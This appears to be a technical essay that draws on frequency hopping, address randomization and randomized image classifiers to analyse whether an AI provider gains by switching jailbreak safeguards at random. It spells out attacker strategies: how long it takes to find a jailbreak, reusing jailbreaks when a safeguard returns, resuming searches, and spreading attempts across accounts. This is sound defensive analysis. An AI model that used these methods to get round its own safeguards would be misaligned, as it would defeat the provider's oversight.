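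In Im and Lee's example, the penalty for hopping is only a fifth of the penalty for being jammed. The radio should stay on a channel for up to six slots against a jammer that sweeps the channels, but it should keep hopping uniformly at random in every slot if the jammer saw the radio's last channel. Similarly, how often a provider should switch safeguards would depend on whether an attacker can tell which safeguard handled the last request.

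### The jammer's reaction time

The jammer in Im and Lee's game can find the radio and jam it within one slot. A slower jammer might still be listening when the radio leaves the channel. *Optimal Dwell Time for Frequency Hopping in a Stackelberg Game* (Yu, Zhu and Li, 2019) models this as a contest between the radio's time on a channel and the jammer's time sensing it.

Let *d* be the time between hops, *t* the part of it that the radio loses to switching, and *s* the jammer's sensing time. Let *p* be the chance that the jammer identifies the right channel. If jamming blocks everything, the share of time that carries data is:

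[(*d* − *t*) − *p* × (*d* − *t* − *s*)] / *d*

This applies when the jammer finishes sensing before the radio leaves. Otherwise, the radio loses only its switching time.

In the simulations by Yu and colleagues, switching takes 50 microseconds and the radio chooses among four values of *d*. The next table shows what happens at each value if the jammer needs 1 millisecond and always identifies the channel correctly.

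| Time between hops | Lost to switching | Lost to jamming | Left for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 ms | 7.5% | 0% | 92.5% |
| 2 ms | 2.5% | 47.5% | 50% |
| 5 ms | 1% | 79% | 20% |
| 100 ms | 0.05% | 98.95% | 1% |

Once the jammer can react in time, the radio can transmit unjammed for only the first millisecond on each channel, however long it stays. Listening for longer makes the jammer more accurate but leaves it less time to jam. The jammer can detect a more powerful radio sooner, so in the simulations a 10-watt radio did worse than radios of 0.1 and 1 watt.

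Caruso, Siino and Morabito (2026), in *Ultra-CAN*, conclude that a radio should spend less time on each channel than the jammer needs to react. They simulated a drone radio that hopped among eight channels every 10 microseconds. A jammer that tried to follow the radio but took longer than 10 microseconds to react never hit it. Hopping made little difference against a jammer that swept the band without listening, which hit 12.2% of transmissions and would have hit 12.5% if the radio had stayed on one channel.

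So hopping helped against the jammer that reacted to the radio but made almost no difference against the one that ignored it. Switching safeguards should likewise make little difference against an attacker who sends a fixed list of jailbreaks. That attacker's success rate would be the list's average across the provider's safeguards, which is no improvement over using a single safeguard if they are all equally good.

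### Keeping one safeguard for a day

Computer security has a similar race in moving target defence, where a defender keeps changing a system's configuration, such as its network addresses or operating system, so that attackers can't rely on what they have learned about it. *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense* (Li and Zheng, 2019) points out that most early work concentrated on which configuration to use next and largely ignored when to change.

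In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, Li, Shen and Zheng (2020) have the defender choose the odds of each move and the time between moves together, to minimize the losses from attacks plus the cost of switching. The attacker needs a time *ξ* to break a configuration and gains nothing until then. If the defender keeps the configuration for a time *τ*, the attacker benefits for *τ* − *ξ*, or not at all if *ξ* is longer than *τ*. The attacker knows the defender's odds and times and also learns the previous configuration, so it is uncertain only about the current one.

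Suppose an automated attacker sends a provider one attempt a minute and needs 200 attempts, or 3 hours and 20 minutes, to find a jailbreak for a particular safeguard. If the provider keeps that safeguard for a day, the attacker has more than 20 hours left to use the jailbreak. If the provider changes safeguards every three hours, the attacker doesn't finish in time. Spreading the search over ten accounts would cut the time to 20 minutes, much as a jammer finds the radio faster by scanning more channels per slot.

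These models suggest that a provider should switch often, probably at every request. In Im and Lee's game, a low hopping cost and a high loss each shorten the stay on a channel, and swapping one system prompt or loaded filter for another costs very little compared with the harm a serious jailbreak could do. The calculation would be different for a provider that switched among complete models, because it would have to keep all of them ready to run.

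A provider that still wanted to keep a safeguard for a while could copy the radio that slows down before it hops, by making the safeguard stricter the longer it has been in force. This would cause more false refusals.

The comparison with radio, however, overstates the provider's protection in one respect. When a radio hops, the jammer has to start its search again and the risk returns to *m*/*M*, but an attacker can keep a jailbreak and use it whenever the same safeguard comes back. An attacker who recognizes the safeguard can even resume an unfinished search, so three-hour periods would delay success in the example above until that safeguard's second turn. Switching faster than the attacker can learn would give lasting protection only if the attacker couldn't carry knowledge from one turn to the next.

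The formula for *τ* − *ξ* also assumes the damage grows with the time the attacker has access. If the attacker wants only one answer, finishing a minute before the switch is as good as finishing a day before it.

### Learning to favour the good channels

Suppose now that hopping is free but the channels differ in quality. In Chen and Zhou's simulations, the radio learned to favour the good channels. The white-box jammer, which knew how the radio's rule worked, hit it about twice as often as it would have hit a radio that hopped uniformly.

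Chen and Zhou measure this exposure by comparing the chance of a hit in each slot with the uniform rate *M*/*K*, where *M* of the *K* channels are under attack.

The radio in the earlier example uses one of its four channels 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. A jammer that has noticed this preference attacks that channel with probability 70% and each of the others with probability 10%. The risk of being jammed is 0.4 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 34%, compared with 25% for uniform hopping.

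Some of this exposure can be avoided without delivering less data. Chen and Zhou combine two learners, one that fits a single model to all conditions and one that fits separate models to different ranges of conditions. On their own, the two delivered almost the same amount of data against the white-box jammer, but the learner with separate models was hit in 13.3% of slots and the single-model learner in 17.2%. A rule that penalized excess risk when choosing between them learned to rely mainly on the safer one. The combined learner was hit in 13.4% of slots and still delivered 3.24 megabits per second, the same as the riskier learner. With 8 to 32 channels, the combined learner's hit rate stayed at about one and a half times the uniform rate.

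To reduce the risk further, the radio has to give up some data. Chen and Zhou's method caps the risk in each slot. If the radio's preferred odds would put the risk above the cap, the method replaces them with the closest odds that meet it, shifting use away from the channels the jammer is most likely to attack. It measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With a cap of 28%, the four-channel radio would use its favourite 30% of the time instead of 40%, and each of the others 23.3%. The radio can always meet a cap at or above the uniform rate by hopping uniformly.

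The table shows the results for 12 channels against the white-box jammer.

| Cap on risk per slot | Slots hit | Data delivered (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 12.4% | 3.21 |
| 12% | 11.4% | 3.17 |
| 11% | 10.7% | 3.11 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 3.01 |
| 9% | 8.9% | 2.81 |
| 8.5% | 8.5% | 2.66 |

Lowering the cap from 14% to 11% loses about 3% of the data, but lowering it from 11% to 8.5% loses another 14%. A mild preference for the good channels therefore provides most of the benefit of favoring them, and removing that remaining preference loses much more data.

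The cap is guaranteed only if the jammer commits to its targets before the radio draws its channel, as in the proof for uniform hopping, and the radio has the correct odds of the jammer targeting each channel. If the radio's estimates are wrong by at most two percentage points on every channel, the true risk can exceed the cap by at most two points. Estimates that accurate would be hard to get against a real opponent, and Chen and Zhou list learned forecasts of the jammer's behaviour as future work.

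### Favouring the best safeguard

A provider could easily fall into the same habit. It might test five safeguards, find that one blocks slightly more jailbreaks than the rest, and use it for 60% of requests. A jailbreak that beats only that safeguard would then work 60% of the time, compared with 20% if the provider used all five equally. Attackers wouldn't need to know the odds in advance, because most of their attempts would face that safeguard, and a search that rewarded success would tend to produce jailbreaks that beat it.

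The provider's evidence about which safeguard is best would also go out of date, because a safeguard can become permanently weaker as attackers practise on it. The jailbreaks they find remain available, whereas a jammer's interference on a radio channel stops when the jammer moves elsewhere. Using the channel doesn't raise its background noise either. A provider that kept updating its preferences might move from one favourite to the next and give attackers extended practice on each.

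A provider can meet Chen and Zhou's assumption about timing more easily than a radio can. If the provider draws a safeguard after each request arrives, the attacker has already chosen the wording. If it draws only once per session or per day, this is true only of the first attempt.

Forecasting which safeguard the next jailbreak will target is much harder, but the provider can limit its risk without a forecast by capping how often it uses any one safeguard. If none handles more than 30% of requests, a jailbreak that beats only one can succeed at most 30% of the time. The provider can still mildly favor some safeguards under this cap. A jailbreak that beats two safeguards, however, could succeed on up to 60% of requests.

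## Memory addresses redrawn after every failed attack

A program's code and data sit at numbered addresses in memory. Some programming errors let an attacker overwrite part of that memory and divert the program to other instructions, but the attacker usually has to know the address of those instructions. Address-space layout randomization (ASLR) hides this address by placing the program's code at a random location when the program starts. The developers of PaX, a security patch for Linux, published the first design in 2001.

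A wrong guess at a memory address usually crashes the program. The restarted program may load at the same location or a new one, so address space layout randomization (ASLR) allows a direct comparison between a defender who redraws a secret after every failed attack and one who doesn't. Researchers have also timed the attack on working server software, whereas the evidence on learning jammers comes mostly from simulations.

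### An attack on a web server

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked the Apache web server on a Linux machine that used PaX. Apache had no known error of the right kind, so they planted one modelled on a real flaw in an add-on module. The machine's 32-bit addresses left PaX only 16 random bits for the location the attacker had to find, or 65,536 possibilities. Apache runs many copies of itself to handle visitors and replaces a crashed copy with one that has the same memory layout, so the location stayed the same however often the attack failed.

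In ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range of 29 to 810 seconds. The expected number of attempts was 32,768, which works out to roughly 150 per second over the average time.

PaX had randomized much more than 16 bits. It drew separate locations for three areas of memory, and the usual attack of this type needed secrets from two of them. An attacker had to search 40 bits to guess both secrets together, or 25 bits to guess them one at a time. Shacham and colleagues found a variant that needed only one 16-bit secret, which made the search at least 500 times shorter. The strength of the defence therefore depended on how many secrets the easiest attack needed, and the defenders had overestimated that number.

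The developer of grsecurity, a set of Linux security patches that includes PaX, called the test unrealistic in a message that Eren (2004) quoted on the Dailydave mailing list. The attacking machine was apparently on the same local network as the server, where connections are about a hundred times faster than over the internet, and Apache accepted 150 connections at once. Those are fair objections to the 216-second figure, but the number of attempts doesn't depend on network speed.

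### Counting the attempts

Suppose there are *N* equally likely locations, and a failed attempt reveals only that the code was not at the location the attacker guessed.

If the location stays fixed, the attacker can try each one once. The right location is equally likely to come up on the first attempt, the second, or any other up to the *N*th, so the average number of attempts is

(1 + 2 + … + *N*) / *N* = (*N* + 1) / 2

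If the defender redraws the location after every failure, it no longer helps to rule locations out. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/*N*, whatever happened before. Call the average number of attempts *A*. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − 1/*N* it fails and leaves the attacker back at the start, with *A* attempts still to make on average:

*A* = 1 + (1 − 1/*N*) × *A*, which gives *A* = *N*

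Redrawing therefore multiplies the work by 2*N*/(*N* + 1), which is always less than 2.

| Possible locations | Average attempts if fixed | Average attempts if redrawn | Increase in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 times |
| 65,536 | 32,768.5 | 65,536 | 1.99997 times |

Shacham and colleagues describe the same result as a gain of at most one bit of security, equivalent to doubling the number of possible locations. At the speed of their attack on Apache, redrawing would have raised the average time from 216 seconds to about seven minutes.

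The averages leave out one real advantage of redrawing, which is that the attacker can never be sure of finishing. The design document of PaX gives the chance of success within *k* attempts as *k*/*N* for a fixed location (up to *k* = *N*) and 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)*ᵏ* for a redrawn one. With five locations, the formulas give these figures:

| Attempts | Chance of success if fixed | Chance of success if redrawn |
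|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 49% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% |
| 20 | 100% | 99% |

The two columns differ noticeably only after the attacker has tried a large share of the possible locations. With 65,536 locations, a thousand attempts succeed about 1.5% of the time whether or not the location is redrawn. After 65,536 attempts, the attacker is certain to have found a fixed location and has a 63% chance of having hit a redrawn one. Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using methods from cryptography in *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (2017). For one correct address and *q* attempts, their upper limits on the chance of success are *q*/*N* with redrawing and *q*/(*N* − *q*) without, which are almost equal when *q* is small compared with *N*.

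### Why one success is enough

Studying past failures doesn't help an attacker find a redrawn address, just as it doesn't help a jammer predict a uniformly chosen frequency. The attacker still gets in, because one success is worth far more to the attacker than one hit is to a jammer.

When a jammer hits the right frequency, the radio loses only one slot. In the Apache attack, the right guess gave Shacham and colleagues a command line on the server. They no longer needed to guess after that, and moving the code would not have removed them.

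Suppose a radio has five channels and a jammer can block one at a time. If the radio never changes channel, the jammer finds it in the third slot on average and stays there, so it hits 98 slots out of 100. Picking a new channel at random for every slot reduces that to 20. Redrawing does very little against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

| Five equally likely possibilities | Secret stays fixed | Secret redrawn each time |
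|---|---|---|
| Average slots the jammer hits out of 100 | 98 | 20 |
| Average attempts until an attacker's first success | 3 | 5 |
| Chance that an attacker succeeds within 20 attempts | 100% | 99% |

When losses accumulate, redrawing stops the jammer from turning one discovery into a long run of hits, which divides the damage over a long contest by nearly *N*. If a single success decides the contest, redrawing only lengthens the wait for that success, by a factor of less than 2.

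### When a failure reveals more than a miss

The limit of 2 assumes that each failed attack rules out only one location. Redrawing helps much more when failures reveal more than that.

Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, describes such a case on the iPhone. The phone used to keep its system libraries at one random location until it restarted. An attacker could tell remotely whether a message had crashed the service that received it. Each well-chosen message ruled out a large share of the remaining locations, so about 20 were enough to find the libraries. In iOS 14, released in 2020, Apple made the phone move the libraries after a crash of this kind, so what the attacker had learned about the old location was no longer useful and they had to go back to guessing.

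When there are 65,536 possible locations, an attacker can identify a fixed one from 16 yes-or-no answers that each halve the possibilities, but needs 65,536 guesses on average if the location is redrawn after every failed attempt.

Ochoa and colleagues discuss a similar attack on a defence that scrambles a program's instructions with a secret 32-bit key. The attackers could test the key eight bits at a time, which takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses instead of about 4.3 billion. This worked only because the key stayed the same between guesses.

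Switching safeguards would likewise help a provider more if attackers can learn a lot about a safeguard from its refusals. If they learn only that the attempt failed, the gain is the small one in the tables.

### More locations and fewer attempts

Since redrawing achieved so little against plain guessing, defenders had to increase the number of locations or reduce the number of attempts.

Computers with 64-bit addresses have far more room to hide code. Shacham and colleagues expected these addresses to have at least 40 random bits, or about a trillion possible locations. An attacker making 150 attempts per second would need more than a century on average to find a fixed location. Increasing the 32-bit design from 16 random bits to its maximum of 20 would only have lengthened the attack from 216 seconds to about an hour.

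These extra locations take the defender almost no work to add, because the code runs equally well at any of them. A language model provider, by contrast, has to build and test each safeguard, so it might manage five or ten, but not 65,536.

At least some parts of memory in actual systems have fewer random bits than the 40 that Shacham and colleagues expected. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) gives 28 bits for the location of libraries on Linux, which means an attacker needs about 134 million attempts on average, or ten days at the speed of the Apache attack. The protection also depends on someone noticing the 150 crashes a second that such an attack causes.

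The PaX developers recommended from the start that systems detect repeated crashes and react to them, though PaX itself left this to others, as PaX Team (2006) explained in a forum post. Shacham and colleagues doubted that reacting to crashes would work. If a server shuts down after a crash, anyone can take it offline by crashing it, and they cited an estimate that Amazon lost $180,000 for each hour of downtime. If the server tolerates nine crashes a minute, the attacker can make nine attempts a minute and still finish in two and a half days on average. Blocking the source of the attack doesn't stop someone who controls thousands of machines.

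The grsecurity developer replied that a sensible system would react after fewer than five crashes, and that an hour offline could cost a company less than the theft of 100,000 credit card numbers. Each crash can also leave a record that helps the defender find and fix the programming error, so the attacker risks losing the whole method with each failed guess.

With 65,536 possible locations, an attacker who gets five attempts has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of success, whether or not the defender redraws the location after each failure. With only five locations, the attacker always succeeds if the location is fixed and succeeds about two times in three if it is redrawn. A limit on attempts therefore works well only when there are many possibilities.

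Later systems mostly slow the attacker down instead of shutting the service off. Groß measured how long Apple's software waits before it restarts a service that keeps crashing. The first few delays are 10 seconds each, then they double until they reach 20 minutes. Groß estimated that these delays would lengthen an attack from a few minutes to between several hours and half a day. At one attempt every 20 minutes, a search that averages 65,536 attempts would take about two and a half years. But an attacker facing the same delays could still try five possibilities in the first 50 seconds.

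The number of possible memory locations still matters even when the layout is redrawn, as a flaw in OpenSSH's remote-login software shows (OpenSSH, 2024). The software normally redraws the layout for every connection, but in laboratory tests on 32-bit Linux, attackers still got in after an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections. The attack also depended on precise timing, so not all of that time was spent guessing addresses. Nobody had demonstrated it on a 64-bit system when OpenSSH published its fix. The same release also began blocking network addresses whose connections crash the server, with longer blocks for repeated crashes.

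### How well the defence holds now

ASLR remains standard, and developers still add it to systems that lack it. In *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, Wollman and Hastings (2026) added it to a small operating system used in cloud computing. But the quality of the randomness varies a good deal.

*The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) measured where Windows 11, macOS and Ubuntu Linux place things in memory over many program starts and reboots. Linux randomized most areas well, though a change made for speed in version 5.18 sharply reduced the randomness of library locations. Windows and macOS often randomized program code and libraries poorly, and they redraw some locations only when the computer restarts.

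Some locations came up more often than others, which helps an attacker just as uneven hopping helps a jammer. Others were linked, so leaking one address greatly narrowed the search for another. About 20 bits counts as guessable in the study, and its test attack confirmed that an attacker could quickly get past some current systems.

Attackers can also avoid guessing if they can discover the new addresses within a single attempt, and redrawing between attempts then gives no protection. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which AI models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The test replayed each of the more advanced attacks under several random memory layouts, so an attack that relied on one remembered address would fail. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained full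 control of the V8 process for 21 of the 41 flaws. An attack on V8 has an advantage over the remote attack on Apache, because the attacker's code is already running inside the browser and may be able to work out the current addresses as it runs.

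## Image classifiers chosen at random for each input

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", to a picture. Attackers can often make it assign the wrong label by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. For well over a decade, researchers have tried to stop these attacks by randomizing classifiers, and others have kept breaking the defenses. No other use of randomness against adaptive attackers of machine-learning systems has a longer record.

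In most of the tests, the attacker knows every network and the odds of each being used. Only the current draw is secret, as in the proof for frequency hopping. The attacker may change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, commonly 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. The defence is scored on its accuracy under attack, which is the share of altered pictures it still labels correctly.

### MTDeep

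*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applied moving target defence to image classifiers. The defender trains several networks for the same task and picks one at random to classify each picture. An attacker who has prepared a picture to fool one network can't be sure that network will classify it.

The odds come from a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds. The defender commits to the odds. The attacker, who can learn them by watching the system, then picks the attack that works best against them. The defender therefore chooses the odds that maximize

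(1 − *α*) × accuracy on ordinary pictures + *α* × accuracy under the attacker's best attack

where *α* is the probability that a user is an attacker. When *α* is 0, the defender always uses the most accurate network. When *α* is 1, this is a zero-sum game like Pick-a-Hand, and committing first costs the defender nothing.

Sengupta and colleagues tested random switching with three networks of different designs that read handwritten digits. Without an attack, each network was right 98% to 99% of the time. They then built an attack for each network and measured how often each attack fooled each network.

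| Network in use | Fooled by attack on convolutional network | Fooled by attack on perceptron | Fooled by attack on recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| Recurrent network | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |

Used alone, the best network is wrong 88% of the time under the attack made for it. The best random mix sends 27% of the pictures to the convolutional network, 6% to the perceptron and 67% to the recurrent network. All three attacks then succeed about 71% of the time, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one. Choosing each network equally often would let the attacker succeed 75% of the time. If each attack had fooled only the network it was made for, the best mix would have lowered the attacker's success rate to 31%. Most of the possible benefit was lost because attacks made for one network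 also fooled the others.

Under attack, the best of six well-known image classifiers was 22% accurate, while MTDeep, which chose among them at random, was 42% accurate. MTDeep's best selection probabilities were zero for two of the six.

Sengupta and colleagues also tried digit networks that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with the correct labels attached. They report that MTDeep was wrong about 24% of the time, compared with 20% for the convolutional network alone. That 24% matches equal odds. By my calculation from their published error rates, the best odds would have given about 16%. Either way, switching equally among networks of unequal quality did worse than staying with the best one. (One of the attacks in this test was tried on only 20 pictures.)

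### Differential immunity

Sengupta and colleagues call the property that makes switching worthwhile differential immunity. An attack should work on one network and fail on the others. Their measure of it is

*δ* = min over *u* of [ max *e*(*n*, *u*) − min *e*(*n*, *u*) + 1 ] / [ max *e*(*n*, *u*) + 1 ]

Here *e*(*n*, *u*) is the percentage of pictures on which attack *u* fools network *n*, and the maximum and minimum inside the brackets are over the networks. The added 1s prevent division by zero. A score near 0 means at least one attack works about equally well on every network.

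The attack on the convolutional network has success rates from 63.6% to 88.4% across the digit networks, which gives (88.4 − 63.6 + 1) / (88.4 + 1), or 0.29. The other two attacks give 0.47 and 0.72, so *δ*, the smallest of the three values, is 0.29. For the six photograph networks, Sengupta and colleagues report 0.34, but their formula and published error rates give 0.40.

The measure can overstate the benefit of switching because it depends only on the most and least affected networks. If an attack always fools five of six networks and never fools the sixth, the measure is 1, its maximum. But the attack still succeeds five times in six when each network is equally likely to be chosen.

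A more serious problem is that every attack in these tests was built for one network, while an attacker who knows all the networks can build a single attack against the whole set. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) raised this objection to switching among three to six known networks, since one altered picture might mislead them all.

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) gave some reason to hope otherwise. Its networks had the same design and training but different starting weights, and their weak spots were in different places. But the experiment recorded only where one attack ended up on each network, so the networks could still have had other weak spots in common.

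### Attacks on the average over the draws

Attackers who know a network usually use its gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the network's error. They make a small change to the image in the direction that increases the error most, then recalculate and repeat. Choosing a classifier at random for each input interferes with this because a change that helps fool one classifier may not help fool the next one chosen.

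An attacker can respond by estimating the gradient over many random draws and following the average. This leads towards a picture that works well across the range of networks the defence might choose, so the attacker doesn't need to predict which one it will use. The proof for frequency hopping doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that jamming one channel leaves the others untouched, whereas one change to a picture can affect every network.

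In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use. The researchers defeated six of those completely and one partially.

Three of the broken defences made random changes to the picture or the network, and accuracy under attack fell to 0% for all three. One resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought attacking a much larger set of random patterns would be computationally impossible. Another switched off randomly chosen parts of the network.

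Athalye and colleagues also tested these two defences more strictly, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still 0% for the resizing defence and below 10% for the other. The altered pictures fooled the classifier on nearly every random draw, so the attacks didn't depend on a lucky one.

Often the attacker doesn't need to average over random draws deliberately. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues attacked five random defences that others had already broken by averaging (*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*). They used a standard attack with only one random draw per step, and adjusted the number and size of the steps. It succeeded on 96% to 100% of pictures. Against the resizing defence it needed 200 gradient calculations, compared with 30,000 in the original attack.

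Their explanation is that an attack with many steps faces many random choices of classifier, so the randomness averages out. This is a risk for switching in general, because an attacker who keeps adjusting one attack against a changing defence may end up with an attack that works on most of the defences in the set.

### Random changes that a classifier learns to ignore

More randomness should make averaging harder, but it also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Designers usually restore accuracy by training the classifier on randomly altered pictures, but Gao and colleagues show that this training tends to remove the protection.

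They prove it in a simple model where each picture is a single number. The numbers for the two classes follow bell curves centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier uses the number's sign to choose the class. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 to each picture before it is classified. The next table applies their formulas to an attacker who can shift each number by 0.5 and a defence whose random number has a standard deviation of 1.

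| Defence | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random number added, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained classifier, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the survival rate in the last column, which rises when the random number is added. But the classifier gets fewer pictures right under attack than it did with no defence. The survival rate rises only because the defence has already caused errors on many of the pictures that an attacker could have made the classifier get wrong. As retraining and voting restore the accuracy, the apparent protection disappears. They prove that in this model the protection strictly decreases as the classifier becomes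 better at ignoring the random changes, and their experiments on photographs showed the same trade-off.

The theorem applies to a single classifier that sees randomly altered pictures. Separately trained classifiers could all be accurate and still fail on different pictures. In a summary of their paper *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) suggest using randomness in roughly this way, by dividing a task into independent parts so that an attack on one doesn't transfer to the others.

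### A proof that mixing can help

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) make the strongest theoretical case for switching. They treat the problem as a game between a defender who chooses a classifier and an attacker who chooses how to alter each picture. If neither side randomizes, the game never settles, because the defender can always retrain against the current attack and the attacker can always find a better attack on the retrained classifier.

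Their main theorem is that for any single classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers has a lower risk under attack. The defender starts with the original classifier, works out the best attack on it, and adds a second classifier that is the best response to that attack.

They illustrate the idea with a small set of points. An attacker can succeed on 8 of them against the original classifier and on 7 after adversarial training. With an equal mixture, 6 of the original 8 attacks work only half the time and 2 still always work, but 3 new attacks also work half the time. The expected total is 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5, slightly fewer than the 7 after adversarial training.

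The theorem assumes two classes, an attacker who doesn't randomize, and a penalty for attacking. In one version, the attacker loses *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, for each picture they alter. Pinot and colleagues add the penalty because real attackers have limited resources and may want to avoid detection.

The proof depends heavily on that penalty. The original classifier must handle a share of the pictures larger than both *λ* and 1 − *λ*. If *λ* is 0.3, it must handle more than 70% of them. An attack that fools only the second classifier then works less than 30% of the time, which isn't worth a penalty of 0.3. The second classifier therefore gives some protection against attacks on the original without attracting attacks of its own. But as *λ* approaches 0, the range of odds the theorem covers shrinks to nothing. The penalty may be close to 0 for a jailbreaker who can open new accounts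 freely and send requests for almost nothing.

The theorem also doesn't quantify the improvement, so Pinot and colleagues tested a version of the mixture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one network adversarially and a second on adversarial examples made against the first, then used the second for 20% of pictures. The mixture kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures was three percentage points lower. The attack used the exact average over both networks, so the criticism that had discredited earlier random defences did not seem to apply.

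### Why the test was too favourable

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that following the average gradient can miss attacks that work.

Suppose a picture is a point on a map. One classifier makes a mistake if the attacker moves the point at least 1 kilometre east, and another if the attacker moves it at least 1 kilometre north. The attacker can move it 1.2 kilometres in total. The average gradient points north-east. Moving the point 1.2 kilometres that way takes it only 0.85 kilometres east and 0.85 kilometres north, which fools neither classifier. Moving it due east would fool the first classifier, which is drawn half the time. A test based on the average gradient would therefore record perfect robustness when the true figure is 50%.

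Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that considers the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the defence's average accuracy. They used it on pairs of networks trained with Pinot and colleagues' method.

| Picture set | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, average-gradient attack | Random pair, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
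| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The pair looked much better than the single network under the old attack but was worse under the new one, so the defender would have done better to use the first network every time. The second network had almost no robustness. It was used for about one picture in ten in these tests, and losing a tenth of 45.7% leaves about 41%, close to the result for CIFAR-10.

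Another of their experiments is more relevant to switching among equally good safeguards. It used three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on pictures altered to fool one of the others, but attacks on the network itself always worked. This set would score about 0.87 on Sengupta and colleagues' scale, three times as high as the digit networks.

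If attackers could do no better than target a single network, choosing among the three with equal probability would give an accuracy of about 58%. The average-gradient attack lowered accuracy to 43.4%, and the new attack lowered it to 14.9%. A picture altered by the new attack therefore fooled about 2.6 of the three networks on average. Attacks built for the whole set usually worked on most of it, even though attacks built for one network hardly transferred to the others.

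### When switching between classifiers helps

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when it helps to switch between two classifiers. Let *η*₁ and *η*₂ be the shares of pictures on which an attacker can fool each one. Let *D* be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same change. Switching beats the better classifier if and only if

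*D* > |*η*₁ − *η*₂|

When this is true, equal odds are best, and the attacker succeeds at a rate of

(*η*₁ + *η*₂ − *D*) / 2

For example, an attacker might be able to fool each of two classifiers on half of all pictures. If the same change always fools both, *D* is 0 and switching gives no benefit. If the attacker has to choose which classifier to fool on 20% of pictures, the attacker's success rate falls from 50% to 40%. The lowest rate that switching could achieve is 25%, when the attacker has to choose on every vulnerable picture.

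The condition also explains what went wrong with Pinot and colleagues' pair. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could fool the first network on 54.3% of pictures and the second on practically all. To meet the condition, *D* would have had to exceed 45.7%, so on more than five-sixths of the pictures where the first network was vulnerable, every change that fooled it would have had to fail against the second.

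This result holds without a penalty or any assumption about how the classifiers work. It assumes that the attacker knows the odds, finds the best possible change for each picture and gets one attempt. The same counting works for other fixed sets of allowed changes, so the result isn't limited to changes too small to see.

If *M* classifiers are each vulnerable at rate *η*, switching among them at random can't reduce the attacker's success rate below *η*/*M*, the same result as for frequency hopping. The rate can fall that low only if no attack works on two of the classifiers. A random mixture is also never more vulnerable than its most vulnerable classifier.

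Dbouk and Shanbhag then trained networks for switching and tested them with a version of their stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, switching among five small networks raised accuracy under attack from 42.0% to 47.4%. Larger designs improved from 46.2% to 49.9% with five networks and from 48.7% to 52.1% with four. The attacker still succeeded on 52.6% of pictures against the five small networks. The theoretical minimum was about 12% if all five were as robust as the first, but attacks that worked on several networks removed nearly all of that potential benefit.

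Even five networks trained separately, with no attempt to make them differ, reached 45.8%, so trying to make the networks fail differently added less than two points. Switching did save computing power, because picking one of four networks at random for each picture was about as robust as running all four together and needed only a quarter of the computation.

### Sending the same picture again

All these figures are for one attempt per picture. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who sends the same altered picture repeatedly and needs it to work only once. If a random classifier labels the picture correctly with probability *p* each time, it labels it correctly *N* times in a row with probability *p*ᴺ. A classifier with no randomness gives the same answer every time, so resending the picture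 doesn't help the attacker.

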